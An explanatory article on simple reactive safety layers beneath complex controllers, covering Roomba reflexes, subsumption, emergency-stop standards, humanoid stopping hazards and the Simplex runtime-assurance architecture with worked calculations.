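# Simple reactive safety layers beneath complex controllers

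## What a reactive safety layer is and how it came to sit beneath planners

A reactive safety layer is a small mechanism that turns current sensor readings directly into a protective action, with little or no planning. It runs alongside a more complicated controller and can override that controller's commands. Engineers fit such layers to vacuum cleaners, factory robots, cars and aircraft. In each case, the plant is the physical system under control, and the upper controller is whatever normally steers it, which may be a route planner, a learned policy (a control rule that a program acquired through training) or a human operator. The safety layer sits "beneath" the upper controller because it is closer to the motors and brakes, so commands must pass through it to reach them.

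*Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot* (Jones and Mass, 2004), a patent held by the Roomba's maker iRobot, describes one example, a round floor-cleaning robot with two bump sensors at the front, four cliff sensors, and a sensor that detects a wheel hanging free. Each cliff sensor shines infrared light at the floor and measures the reflection, which disappears where the floor drops away. When a cliff sensor fires, an avoidance behaviour overrides the cleaning program, whether it is driving a spiral, following a wall or crossing the room, and rotates the robot until the sensor detects floor again. If the cliff signal lasts ten seconds, the robot shuts off.

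In this machine, the wheeled chassis is the plant, the cleaning program is the upper controller, and the bump and cliff responses are the safety layer. The cliff response needs no information about the robot's position in the room or why it was heading for the stairs.

### Planning and reacting

Until the mid-1980s, most researchers thought a mobile robot should use a different design, called sense-plan-act. One component built a model of the world from sensor data, a second searched for a sequence of actions leading to the goal, and a third carried out the sequence. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), a history of robot control software from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives two reasons why this worked badly. Planning takes time, and the world can change before the plan is ready. A step can also turn out differently from what the plan assumed, and the robot then carries out the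 remaining steps in a situation they weren't planned for. Gat calls the symptom "running researcher syndrome", in which a researcher chases the robot to press its emergency stop button after it makes a wrong turn.

Direct sensor-to-action control avoids both problems because it stores almost nothing. It reads the sensors, acts, and reads them again, so it has no model to go out of date. However, it works only as well as its sensors do at that instant. Sound from an ultrasonic range sensor can glance off a wall as light does off a mirror. The sensor then registers open space, and a purely reactive robot may drive into the wall. Gat points out that a robot with a record of the wall from a moment earlier could have avoided the crash.

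### Brooks's layers and the robot Allen

The best-known break with sense-plan-act came from Rodney Brooks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, objected that in the usual design every stage, from perception to motor control, had to exist before the robot could do anything. He divided the problem by behaviour instead. Level 0 was to avoid contact with objects, level 1 to wander without hitting things, level 2 to explore, and so on up to level 7, which involved reasoning about how objects behave. A designer would build level 0 as a complete control system, debug it thoroughly, never alter it after that, and then add the next level on top. He called this a subsumption architecture. Levels 0 and 1 were running when the paper appeared, and level 2 was partly built.

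Brooks does not name the robot in the 1986 paper but calls it Allen in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). It was about 17 inches across and carried a ring of twelve sonar range sensors. Its lowest layer had two tactics. The first treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, so an echo at distance d in direction u contributed a force proportional to −u/d². When the sum of these forces passed a threshold, the robot moved in the resulting direction. The second was a reflex in which a module named Collide monitored the sonar readings and sent a halt signal whenever an object lay dead ahead. Collide had no input for whether the robot was moving, so it also sent the signal when the robot was stationary, which had no effect.

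Over several hours in a laboratory and a machine room, Allen hit nothing, and two people could herd it through doorways by walking towards it. This is weak evidence by the standards of safety engineering. Brooks conceded that a fast enough object or a very cluttered room might still cause a collision, and that the trials had deliberately used slow-moving obstacles.

Brooks's architecture gives higher layers priority over lower ones, the reverse of the safety pattern, so Allen was not the first example of that pattern. A higher layer takes control by suppressing a lower one, replacing the signal on the lower layer's wire with its own. The level 1 module that steered Allen's wandering did this to the level 0 command to move away from obstacles. It included the same repulsive forces in its own calculation, so Allen still avoided obstacles, but under the higher layer's control. If a higher layer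 failed to produce a result in time, the lower one carried on, but the architecture did not stop a bad result that arrived on time.

Levels 1 and 2 did not suppress the halt signal, and Brooks later reported that the halt reflex operated "autonomously and unchanged" beneath them. But this was a design choice for one robot, and the architecture would have allowed a later layer to suppress the signal. In the safety pattern, the designer makes the choice permanent, so the lowest layer overrides all the others and cannot be overridden. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who experimented with subsumption and published their criticisms in 1991, had already found a need for this. One of the complaints Gat quotes is that "sometimes the low level should override higher levels."

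### How planners and maps came back

Subsumption robots moved quickly and avoided obstacles well, but they proved hard to extend to longer tasks. Around 1990, at least three groups arrived more or less independently at a compromise that Gat calls the three-layer architecture, which brought back planning but put fast feedback loops between the plan and the motors. The bottom layer, the controller, runs these loops with almost no memory. The middle layer, the sequencer, selects which loops are active and keeps track of what has happened so far. The top layer, the deliberator, does the slow work of planning and search. Gat traces the earliest description of the architecture to a 1989 thesis by James Firby.

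Gat's own robot Alfred shows what this looked like in practice. At a 1993 robot contest Alfred came second in an event that involved escaping from a furnished office, and was the only entrant to complete another, in which robots had to deliver coffee in a maze. At the core of its bottom layer was a routine that was always running:

- after a collision while moving forward, back up slowly for a few seconds;
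- after a collision while reversing, stop for a few seconds;
- with an obstacle in the near zone, stop;
- with an obstacle in the farther zone, slow down;
- otherwise, gradually increase speed up to a maximum.

Alfred slowed at once after a single obstacle reading but sped up again only after a run of clear readings, so it slowed reliably in cluttered areas even when many echoes went missing. In the simplest form of wall-following, Gat explains, one lost echo makes the wall seem suddenly far away, and the robot turns towards the wall and hits it unless the safety routine stops the robot. Gat gave Alfred a better wall-follower and left the safety routine running underneath it.

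The consumer version came from the same laboratory as Allen. Joe Jones, one of the Roomba's designers, had joined the research staff of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab in the early 1980s. Jones (2020), in *Don't Fear the Robot*, reduces the Roomba's program to two behaviours. Cruise uses no sensors and constantly commands the motors to drive forward. Escape reads the two switches behind the bumper and spins the robot away from the side that was hit. When both issue commands at once, a piece of code called an arbiter passes on the higher-priority command, which is the one from Escape, the sensor-driven reflex, as Hartley and Pipitone had wanted.

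The first Roomba, though, had no planner for a safety layer to override. It went on sale in September 2002 without a map, because position sensing would have added over $1,000 to its cost. The robot covered the floor by bumping into furniture and turning away, so its bump reflex served both cleaning and protection. The cliff response is a clearer example of a safety layer, but in the design that Jones and Mass patented, only priority separated it from the cleaning behaviours. Both ran on the same cheap microcontroller, which had 256 bytes of working memory.

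Later cleaning robot designs added maps but kept the reflexes. A patent application titled *Navigational Control System for a Robotic Device* covers a cleaning robot that stores a map of its surroundings and still has a bump sensor and a prioritized arbitration scheme. In *Autonomous mobile robot*, another iRobot patent, Schnittman and Bushman (2016) added a unit that measures the robot's position and orientation and feeds its readings into a behaviour system. Patents show what engineers designed, but companies do not build everything they patent. The documentation for iRobot's Create 3, a robot for people who want to write their own control programs, is more direct evidence. According to iRobot's *Reflexes*, the bump, cliff and wheel-drop reflexes temporarily override any command from the user. The upper controller can therefore be any program the user writes, even one with many mistakes.

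This approach is now used outside the laboratory. The publisher of *Dancing with Roomba* (Jones, 2026) puts sales of the Roomba alone at nearly 50 million.

### The central claim and its five premises

The pattern rests on the claim that a small layer, once engineers have checked it thoroughly, can bound the behaviour of any controller above it. Engineers then need to verify only the layer, not the planner or the user's program, and the layer can be very small. Brooks's group built two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, whose entire three-layer program fitted on a chip of 256 logic gates. The top layer chased moving objects and the bottom layer stopped the car before it hit them. Each car had four one-bit sensors, which can produce only sixteen joint readings, so an engineer can check them all by hand. Timers and stored states add more cases, but still few enough to check. Emergency stops apply the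 same idea, except that a person instead of a sensor triggers the stop. Simplex, a software design, replaces the reflex with a complete verified controller.

The claim depends on five premises:

1. Statement: designers can describe the harm as a set of states that the plant must avoid.
2. Escape: whenever the layer has to act, some available action will still keep the plant out of those states.
3. Sensing: the sensors register the danger early enough for that action to work.
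4. Effect: the action does to the plant what the design assumes it will do.
5. Last word: nothing above the layer can block it, delay it or switch it off.

Satisfying these premises can take a lot of design work even for a vacuum-sized robot like the Create 3. Its cliff sensors are all at the front, so the sensing premise fails whenever it reverses. iRobot's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides* describes a workaround in which the robot may back up only briefly, and only after it has tested the ground by driving forward. If someone picks it up and puts it down elsewhere, it immediately loses permission to back up.

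Speed matters too, because a robot going too fast will roll over the edge after the sensor has fired. The default settings therefore cap its speed at 0.306 metres per second, but a user who switches off the safety features can drive it at 0.460. Stopping distance at constant deceleration is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. If the documented acceleration limit of 0.9 metres per second squared also applies to braking, the robot needs about 5 centimetres to stop from the lower speed and about 12 from the higher one, before any allowance for reaction time. The option to switch off the safety features also bears on the fifth premise, because it gives final authority over this robot to whoever can change a software parameter.

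### Safety and liveness

If all five premises hold, the layer guarantees that certain things will never happen, but not that the plant will do its job. Computer scientists call the first kind of guarantee safety and the second liveness. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in a 1977 paper, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made it exact. The 1985 paper models a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, σ = s₀s₁s₂…, and a property P as a set of such runs.

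P is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can make the run satisfy P. Formally, for every run σ outside P there is an i such that σᵢβ lies outside P for every continuation β, where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β such that αβ lies in P.

"The robot never falls down the stairs" is a safety property, and "the robot eventually cleans every part of the floor" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a full specification of a cleaning robot can always be split this way. "The robot cleans the floor within two hours" is also a safety property under these definitions, though everyday language might not call it one, because if the floor isn't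 clean after two hours, nothing the robot does later can correct the failure.

A reactive layer suits safety properties because their violations happen at a definite moment, and a sensor may be able to detect that moment approaching. A liveness violation has no such moment to trigger a reflex, because at any given time the robot might still reach the kitchen.

The early robots therefore needed other mechanisms to keep them working. When a sonar error led Allen to choose a goal on the far side of a wall, it stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall roughly cancelled out, and stayed there until a higher-level module detected that it was idle and began a new search. Alfred's avoidance code did not turn the robot when an obstacle was straight ahead, and left the choice of direction to the sequencer. For the same reason, Jones and Mass gave their cleaner escape behaviours, such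 as a large turn whenever the bumper had stayed pressed for five seconds.

Stopping works well as a reflex for a vacuum cleaner because a vacuum cleaner that does nothing satisfies almost every safety property. An aircraft in flight that does nothing, however, will violate the safety property "the aircraft does not hit the ground." The software newsletter Computer Things remarks that a system which just sits there satisfies every safety property, since it never does anything bad, but this is not true in general.

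## Emergency stops and the assumption of a safe state

An emergency stop button relies on the machine being harmless once it has stopped. Engineers call a condition a safe state if the machine can remain in it without causing harm. For a conveyor, a lathe or a robot arm bolted to the floor, standing still with the power off is usually a safe state. It is also convenient, because cutting the power takes no planning.

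ISO 13850, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for emergency stops (ISO, 2015), requires that a single human action start the stop, that the stop override every other function in every operating mode, and that it stay in force until someone resets it by hand. Resetting must not restart the machine. The design must also let a person decide to press the button without having to consider the consequences. The override rule makes the last-word premise a requirement, but the button still depends on someone nearby to notice the danger. People react slowly and are sometimes not looking, so ISO requires that the button supplement guards and sensors, not replace them. The 2015 edition is still current, though ISO began a periodic review of it in October 2025.

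### How the stop circuit works

An emergency stop button usually has normally closed contacts, which carry current until someone presses the button and forces them apart. That current holds a contactor closed. The contactor is a heavy relay that feeds the motors, and a spring opens it when the current stops. A cut cable, a loose terminal or a dead power supply therefore stops the machine just as the button does. If pressing the button closed the contacts instead, a cut cable would leave the machine running, and nobody would find out until they pressed the button and the machine didn't stop.

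This circuit can still fail dangerously, for instance if the contactor's contacts weld together. Designers therefore run two channels from the button to two contactors in series, either of which can cut the motor supply. A monitoring circuit checks that both have opened and blocks a restart if one has not. None of this depends on the program that steers the machine, so the motors lose power even if the program keeps commanding full speed.

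MiR's *Safety functions overview* for a wheeled mobile robot lists spring-applied brakes that engage when someone presses the emergency stop. Springs push the brakes on and power holds them off, so the brakes also hold the robot in place if it loses power.

A robot that walks around a site can't trail a cable to a button, so the stop signal has to travel by radio. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes how this works on Spot, the company's four-legged robot. A program on another computer must keep checking in with the robot. Each reply from the robot contains a number, and the program must send that number back with every bit flipped to show that it is still running and receiving messages. If no correct answer arrives before a timer runs out, the robot cuts motor power, so a lost connection stops the robot just as a cut cable would stop a machine with a wired button.

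However, this protection depends on its settings. The main timer can be set as high as 65,530 seconds, in which case the service would take more than 18 hours to react to a lost connection. Since version 3.3 of the software, users can also operate Spot without the service.

### Three ways to stop

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sorts stops into three categories in IEC 60204-1, its standard for the electrical equipment of machines:

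- Category 0: the power goes off at once, and the machine coasts or brakes mechanically to a halt.
- Category 1: the motors bring the machine to a halt under power, and then the power goes off.
- Category 2: the motors bring the machine to a halt, and the power stays on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. The current edition is the sixth, published in 2016 and amended by IEC (2021). A seventh is in development.

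Category 1 exists because cutting the power can be the worse option even in a factory. Without power, a heavy spindle may coast for much longer than its motor would take to brake it. ISO also notes that some auxiliary equipment, such as the magnetic chucks that hold workpieces, may have to keep running during an emergency stop. An electromagnetic chuck that loses its current can release a part that is still spinning. "Off" can therefore be assumed safe only for the parts of a machine where an engineer has checked that it is.

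### What a reliability rating covers

Engineers call it a dangerous failure when a welded contactor keeps a machine running after someone has pressed the emergency stop, whereas a broken wire that stops the machine for no reason is only a nuisance. Safety standards rate a protective function by its probability of dangerous failure per hour. ISO 13849 groups these rates into performance levels from a to e, with e the strictest, and IEC 61508, a more general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. MiR gives the failure rate, performance level and architecture for each of its robot's safety functions.

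If a stop function has one dangerous failure per million hours, a thousand machines that each run 5,000 hours a year will have about five such failures annually, on average. A failure can hurt someone only if somebody needs the stop before a test or the monitoring circuit reveals the fault.

The rating measures how likely the layer is to act when called on, but not whether the action will help. If a machine is dangerous without power, a highly rated power cut-off is very likely to work when called on and so make the machine dangerous.

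### How far out the sensor has to see

Many machines don't wait for a person to press a button. A laser scanner mounted near the floor can sweep a flat zone around a robot arm and trigger a stop when someone steps in. The zone has to extend far enough that the arm halts before the person reaches it. Engineers long calculated this distance as S = K × T + C, where K is the speed of approach, T the total time to stop, and C an allowance for how far a body can intrude before the sensor reacts. ISO revised the standard behind the formula, ISO 13855, in 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the current version, which has two allowances:

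S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

K is 1,600 millimetres per second for a walking person and 2,000 for a moving hand or arm. T is the sum of the safety electronics' response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. Someone who measures T instead has to use the longest of ten measurements. D_DS is the reach allowance, and Z covers effects such as measurement error, stray reflections and fading brakes.

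For a scanner that detects only legs, Leuze's *Parallel approach*, a sensor manufacturer's calculation aid, sets D_DS at 1,200 millimetres, because a person standing at the edge of the zone can lean that far over it. This alone puts S above 500 millimetres, the threshold above which the walking speed applies.

Suppose the electronics take 0.10 seconds, the arm takes 0.35 seconds to stop, the tolerance is 0.05 seconds, and Z is 100 millimetres. Then T is 0.50 seconds, and S = 1,600 × 0.50 + 1,200 + 100 = 2,100 millimetres. The 1,200-millimetre allowance for leaning is more than half of that distance, and better brakes would not reduce it. Halving the arm's stopping time would shorten the distance by only 280 millimetres.

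The calculation depends on assumptions about people as well as machines. ISO (2024) limits the standard to people aged 14 and over and excludes running, jumping and falling. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres before the arm in this example stopped, and a hand stretched 1.2 metres ahead would reach well past the 2.1 metres. Installers also make mistakes. DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance body, begins a study with the observation that people sometimes give scanner zones the wrong dimensions, and notes that detection is very imprecise at the edges.

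If the robot itself moves, it may travel towards the person while it is stopping. The 2024 edition adds a term for this, which Pilz gives as

S_M = v₀T − (d/2)t_m² + (a/2)t_r²

where v₀ is the robot's starting speed, d its deceleration, t_m the braking time, a any acceleration still possible before the brakes act, and t_r the response time of the safety electronics. Take a robot moving at a steady 1 metre per second that responds in 0.1 seconds and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared for half a second. T is 0.6 seconds, and S_M is 600 − 250 = 350 millimetres. With the same allowances as before, the zone must now reach 960 + 1,200 + 350 + 100 = 2,610 millimetres ahead.

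All of this rests on the assumption that a stopped machine is no longer dangerous. ISO excludes the risk of "gravity falls" from the standard, which matters little for a robot arm on a pedestal but a great deal for a legged robot.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A walking robot stays up because its motors keep correcting its balance. In a simple model, with the robot's mass concentrated at height h above the point where it touches the ground, a small lean soon grows in proportion to e^(t√(g/h)), where t is time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a height of one metre, the lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds. Real legs also fold when their motors lose power, so the model is only a rough guide to how quickly the robot would fall.

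The escape premise can be stated exactly for a stop that cuts the power. Let x be the robot's state at the moment of the cut, including its posture and speed, and let φ(t, x) be its state t seconds later with no power. The cut is safe only if φ(t, x) stays outside the set of harmful states for all t ≥ 0. For a fixed arm with good brakes, nearly every x meets this condition. A humanoid already sitting on the floor would mostly meet it too, but one in mid-stride next to a person does not.

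Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, an engineering trade magazine article, concludes that immediately cutting power to a walking humanoid may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Four legs reduce this problem but don't remove it. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that Spot drops if its motor power is cut abruptly. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures*, for the company's legged robot RBQ, warns that the legs do not lock after a power cut and that the robot can still slide on stairs, slopes or slippery floors. These warnings are hard to reconcile with ISO's rule that nobody should have to think about consequences before pressing the button, because an operator who sees RBQ about to hit someone on a staircase has a reason to hesitate.

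The obvious remedy is a category 1 stop, in which the robot gets into a stable posture before losing power. Boston Dynamics' Spot has a setting for this, SETTLE_THEN_CUT, in which the robot tries to stop and sit down before the power goes off.

Sitting down, though, requires working motors and joint sensors, and software that can keep the robot balanced. The stop therefore loses the main advantage of the contactor circuit, which was independence from the control system. If an operator presses the button because the balance software has failed, the robot may be unable to sit, and cutting the power will still make it fall. A controlled stop protects the robot from many dangers, but not from faults in the components that carry it out. One response is Simplex, which switches to a verified controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

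Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the third generation of its humanoid, Digit, at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller separate from the robot's body, and found that Digit fell over when it lost communication with the controller. Losing the signal was supposed to be a safe failure, but it created a new hazard. The company moved the safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop, so that Digit could stop under control after losing contact. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the new computer provides safety functions at performance level d, the second strictest. Agility still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and has kept every Digit it has deployed behind physical barriers.

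### The humanoid standard in preparation

ISO is writing a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. Novanta, a components company that takes part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the project began in July 2025 and has a three-year timeline, which suggests publication around mid-2028. The standard had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026, with many rounds of comment and voting still ahead.

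The draft covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as needing active control to stay balanced. These robots could become unstable without power, so an ordinary emergency stop may not make them safe. The draft includes two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled robots, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it doesn't cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. According to Novanta, the standard is meant to specify safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This suggests it won't prescribe a single way for a humanoid to stop, though the text may change before publication.

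Specifying outcomes requires some way to measure them. A humanoid study group at the IEEE, an engineering association, made stability one of the three themes of its report (IEEE, 2025). According to The Robot Report, the group asked for measurable stability metrics, test methods, and standards for how a robot should behave when it falls. China may set its own standards. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that the country's industry ministry is taking comments from 3 to 9 December 2026 on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety.

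Meanwhile, manufacturers are choosing their own safe states. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Agility's latest humanoid dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, so kneeling is a sensible posture for cutting the power. But kneeling takes time, and that time counts towards T. If the robot needed 1.5 seconds to detect a person and kneel, someone walking at the standard speed would cover 2.4 metres before it finished, without counting any allowance for reach. If the corner were closer than that, the person could reach the robot before it had finished kneeling.

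## Simplex: switching to a verified fallback controller

A plant that can't safely just switch off needs a working fallback controller. A humanoid, for example, needs one to kneel before it cuts its own power. Engineers have to show that the fallback controller works and that it always takes over early enough. The Simplex architecture lets them show both without verifying the upper controller. It was developed by Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, who calls the underlying principle "using simplicity to control complexity", which is also the title of Sha's 2001 paper on it.

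### A fast sort that nobody has verified

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. The output has to be in the right order, while speed is only desirable. Suppose engineers can prove that bubble sort, a slow and very simple method, is correct, but can't prove the same of a faster, more complicated program. They can still use the fast program if they add three safeguards:

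- The fast program can rearrange items only through a small piece of verified code, which does not let it change, add or delete any.
- When the fast program finishes, the verified code goes through the list once to check that it is in order.
- A timer limits how long the fast program may take.

If the fast program runs out of time or its output fails the check, bubble sort sorts the list instead. Checking a list of 1,000 items takes 999 comparisons, whereas sorting it with bubble sort may take 499,500. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that this would still be true if a person replaced the fast program.

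An alternative is to write several complex programs and let them vote. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides summarising Sha's 2001 paper, gives Sha's argument against this. Sha models the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing as R = e^(−kCt/E), where C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. If a given effort produces one program with a 90% chance of getting through a mission, dividing that effort equally between three teams produces three programs with a 73% chance each, and a majority of them will work only 82% of the time.

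If the engineers spend half the budget on the complex program and half on a backup one tenth as complex, the complex program's chance of working drops to 81%, but the backup's is 98%, and at least one of them works 99.6% of the time. This assumes that the two fail independently and that the switch between them always works correctly, and Sha conceded that such assumptions are hard to meet in practice. The backup can be that simple because it covers only the essential requirement. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of teaching slides based on Sha's, gives the example of power steering, where a mechanical linkage still steers the car, with more effort, after the power fails.

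### Checking the state instead of the command

Controlling a machine differs from sorting in two ways. First, a bad command moves something in the world, whereas after a bad sort the items are all still there and bubble sort can start again. Second, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. If a planner steers left around a parked van, a small checker can't determine whether steering right would have been better without solving the planner's problem itself.

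In Sha's solution, the layer checks the state that the command would lead to. It accepts the command, even if it looks strange, when the fallback controller could still bring the plant back to safety from that state, and otherwise rejects it. A Simplex system has three parts: an upper controller, a fallback controller, and a decision module that applies the switching rule. Engineers have to verify only the fallback controller and the decision module.

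In one of Sha's examples, the upper controller is a patient who can press a button for more morphine after surgery, and the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. The upper controller can also be a group of AI agents. *GURU* (2026) describes a system in which a rules engine acts as the decision module between learned agents and validated algorithms.

### The recoverable set

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give an exact definition of the states from which rescue is possible. Let s be the plant's current state, a a command, and f(s, a) the state one control step later. Let U be the set of unsafe states and β(s) the command that the fallback controller would give in state s. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states for which

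- R contains no unsafe state: R ∩ U = ∅;
- the fallback controller never leaves R: if s ∈ R, then f(s, β(s)) ∈ R.

The decision module accepts the upper controller's command a if f(s, a) is in R, and otherwise uses β(s). A plant that starts in R therefore never leaves it, because the module's check guarantees that an accepted command keeps the next state in R, and the second condition guarantees the same for β(s).

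The proof relies on all five premises: engineers can write down U, the plant starts in R, the sensors report s correctly, f describes the plant's actual behavior, and the command the module selects reaches the motors. It assumes nothing about the upper controller, so in principle engineers can retrain or replace that controller without redoing the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that this does not hold under a common way of certifying such layers.

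A car approaching a wall makes a simple example. Its fallback controller just brakes. If the car's speed is v, the delay before the brakes act is τ and the deceleration is b, the car is recoverable only if the gap to the wall is greater than

vτ + v²/2b.

At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 1 + 10 = 11 metres to stop. When it is 8 metres from an obstacle, it hasn't hit anything yet, but the fallback controller can no longer prevent the crash.

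The decision module therefore can't wait until a collision is imminent. If it checked only whether the car would hit the wall within the next 0.1 seconds, it would react about 1 metre from the wall. Even if the brakes engaged instantly, the car would hit the wall at about 9.5 metres per second.

The 11 metres also depends on what happens during the delay. If the upper controller can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared until the brakes act, the car needs 11.6 metres, so the switching rule has to allow for the worst command the upper controller could give. An error in b has a much larger effect. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the car needs 21 metres, and a module designed for a dry road would switch about 10 metres too late.

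### Finding the set with a Lyapunov function

For most plants, nobody can write down the whole recoverable set in one formula like this, so engineers look for a smaller set in which they can prove that every state is recoverable. They usually do this with a Lyapunov function, a kind of distance from the target state that keeps shrinking while the fallback controller is running.

Suppose the plant is linear, so that under the fallback controller its state x changes at the rate ẋ = Ax, where A is a matrix. Engineers try the function V(x) = xᵀPx. To find P, they choose a positive definite matrix Q, often the identity matrix, and solve

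AᵀP + PA = −Q.

V then changes at the rate xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x = −xᵀQx, which is negative everywhere except at the target. If P is also positive definite, the states with V(x) ≤ c form an ellipsoid around the target, and the plant can't leave it because V never rises. If the ellipsoid lies within the safety limits, every state in it is recoverable. According to Foo, Sha searches numerically for the largest ellipsoid that fits and switches to the fallback controller at its boundary. Chemical plants often lack a precise model, so engineers might have to find the recoverable states by experiment.

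Suppose a cart must stay within 1 metre of the middle of a track. Its position is p, its velocity is w, and the fallback controller commands an acceleration of −p − w. With Q as the identity matrix, the equation gives V = 1.5p² + pw + w², and the largest ellipse of this shape that fits on the track is V ≤ 1.25. If the cart is at 0.9 metres and moving outwards at 0.8 metres per second, it is still within its limits, but V is about 2.6. Under the fallback controller, it would reach about 1.11 metres, so it is already too late to switch.

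If the cart is at 0.9 metres but moving inwards at 1 metre per second, V is about 1.32, which is also outside the ellipse. However, the fallback controller would bring the cart into the ellipse within 0.04 seconds without breaking any limit, so this state is recoverable. A decision module that uses the ellipse would needlessly take control away from the upper controller. Underestimating the set of recoverable states is safe, but it restricts what the upper controller can do.

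### The Boeing 777 and Sha's three conditions

Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777, whose flight software has two controllers. The normal one is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft. The secondary one uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can handle.

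Sha counts the older control laws as simple because long use has left little to check. But long use does not prove them correct, particularly when much of it was on a different aircraft. Sha also gives no figures for how often the secondary controller has had to take over, so the example is evidence that Boeing considered the design practical, but not of how well it works.

For a system like this to be safe, Sha requires engineers to verify three properties:

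- Protection: faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple component or the software that does the switching.
- Timeliness: the simple component runs in time.
- Fault tolerance: the simple component works correctly despite every fault in the fault model, which is the list of faults that the designers have assumed can happen.

Protection and timeliness rule out some obvious designs. If both controllers share a processor and the complex one gets stuck in a loop, even a perfect fallback controller may never run. Sha's group planned to put the fallback controller on a separate programmable chip, where operating system faults couldn't affect it. The third property limits the guarantee to faults that someone anticipated.

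### Computing the set while the plant is running

Computing part of the recoverable set during operation can give the upper controller more freedom. Reachability analysis calculates a set containing every state the plant could reach over a given period. In the cart example, it could show that the cart moving inwards is about to enter the ellipse safely, and the decision module would then let the upper controller continue.

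*Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combined a real-time reachability calculation with a calculation done in advance. On an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor must keep upright, the combined method more than doubled the region that the researchers could verify. It also ran on small embedded processors. This matters because reachability calculations for complicated plants can be slow, and a result is useless if it arrives after the control step has ended.

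Another option is to do more of the computation before the system runs. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives switching conditions that take little computation to check. It derives them from a barrier certificate, a function whose value separates unsafe states from those in which the fallback controller can keep the system safe. In simulations of a small power grid under a neural controller, the system switched to the fallback only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

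### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, an upper controller that issued one unrecoverable command stayed off until someone turned it back on. This is safe, but after a single mistake the plant has to rely on a fallback controller that may not be able to finish the task. Neural Simplex, by Phan and colleagues, hands control back automatically and retrains the upper controller, a neural network, while the fallback controller is in charge.

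If the fallback handed control back at the same boundary where it took over, the two controllers would alternate rapidly, so the plant must first move some distance inside that boundary. Phan and colleagues simulated a rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and a braking distance of 0.2 metres. At full speed, the rover needs 0.41 metres of clear space, including margins, to count as recoverable, but the network gets control back only when there are 0.81 metres.

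Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points, and the fallback controller took over in 456 of the runs. While it was in control, the network kept proposing commands, and the software simulated each one without carrying it out and penalised the unrecoverable ones. This produced roughly 71,000 updates to the network. They tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points before and after these updates. The number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, which probably made the improvement larger. Eight failures in 1,000 runs are still too many for a rover without a safety layer.

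The same paper shows how a safety layer can interfere with training. For an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one and trained the network only on the replacement. When they tested the resulting networks without the safety layer, all 1,000 runs ended in an unrecoverable command. Networks penalized during training for their own unrecoverable commands issued none when tested.

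Phan and colleagues' other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its fallback controller can only turn the pump off, since nothing can remove insulin that is already in the body. The decision module therefore has to reject a dose that would later push the patient's blood sugar too low, even if it is still normal at the time. A deliberately undertrained network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, and after retraining it did so in none. This shows that retraining can fix a bad controller, but it is weaker evidence of how much retraining would improve a good one.

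### Fallback controllers that nobody has verified

The hardest part of building a Simplex system is often the verified fallback controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for one by checking its plans during operation. Each control step works as follows:

1. The upper controller proposes a command.
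2. An unverified fallback controller adds a series of further commands, such as braking to a stop.
3. The decision module predicts where the whole sequence would lead. It accepts the sequence only if every state along the way is safe and the plant could go on repeating the last command forever without harm.
4. If the module accepts the sequence, it stores it in place of the old one and carries out the first command. If it rejects the sequence, or runs out of time, it carries out the next command of the old one.

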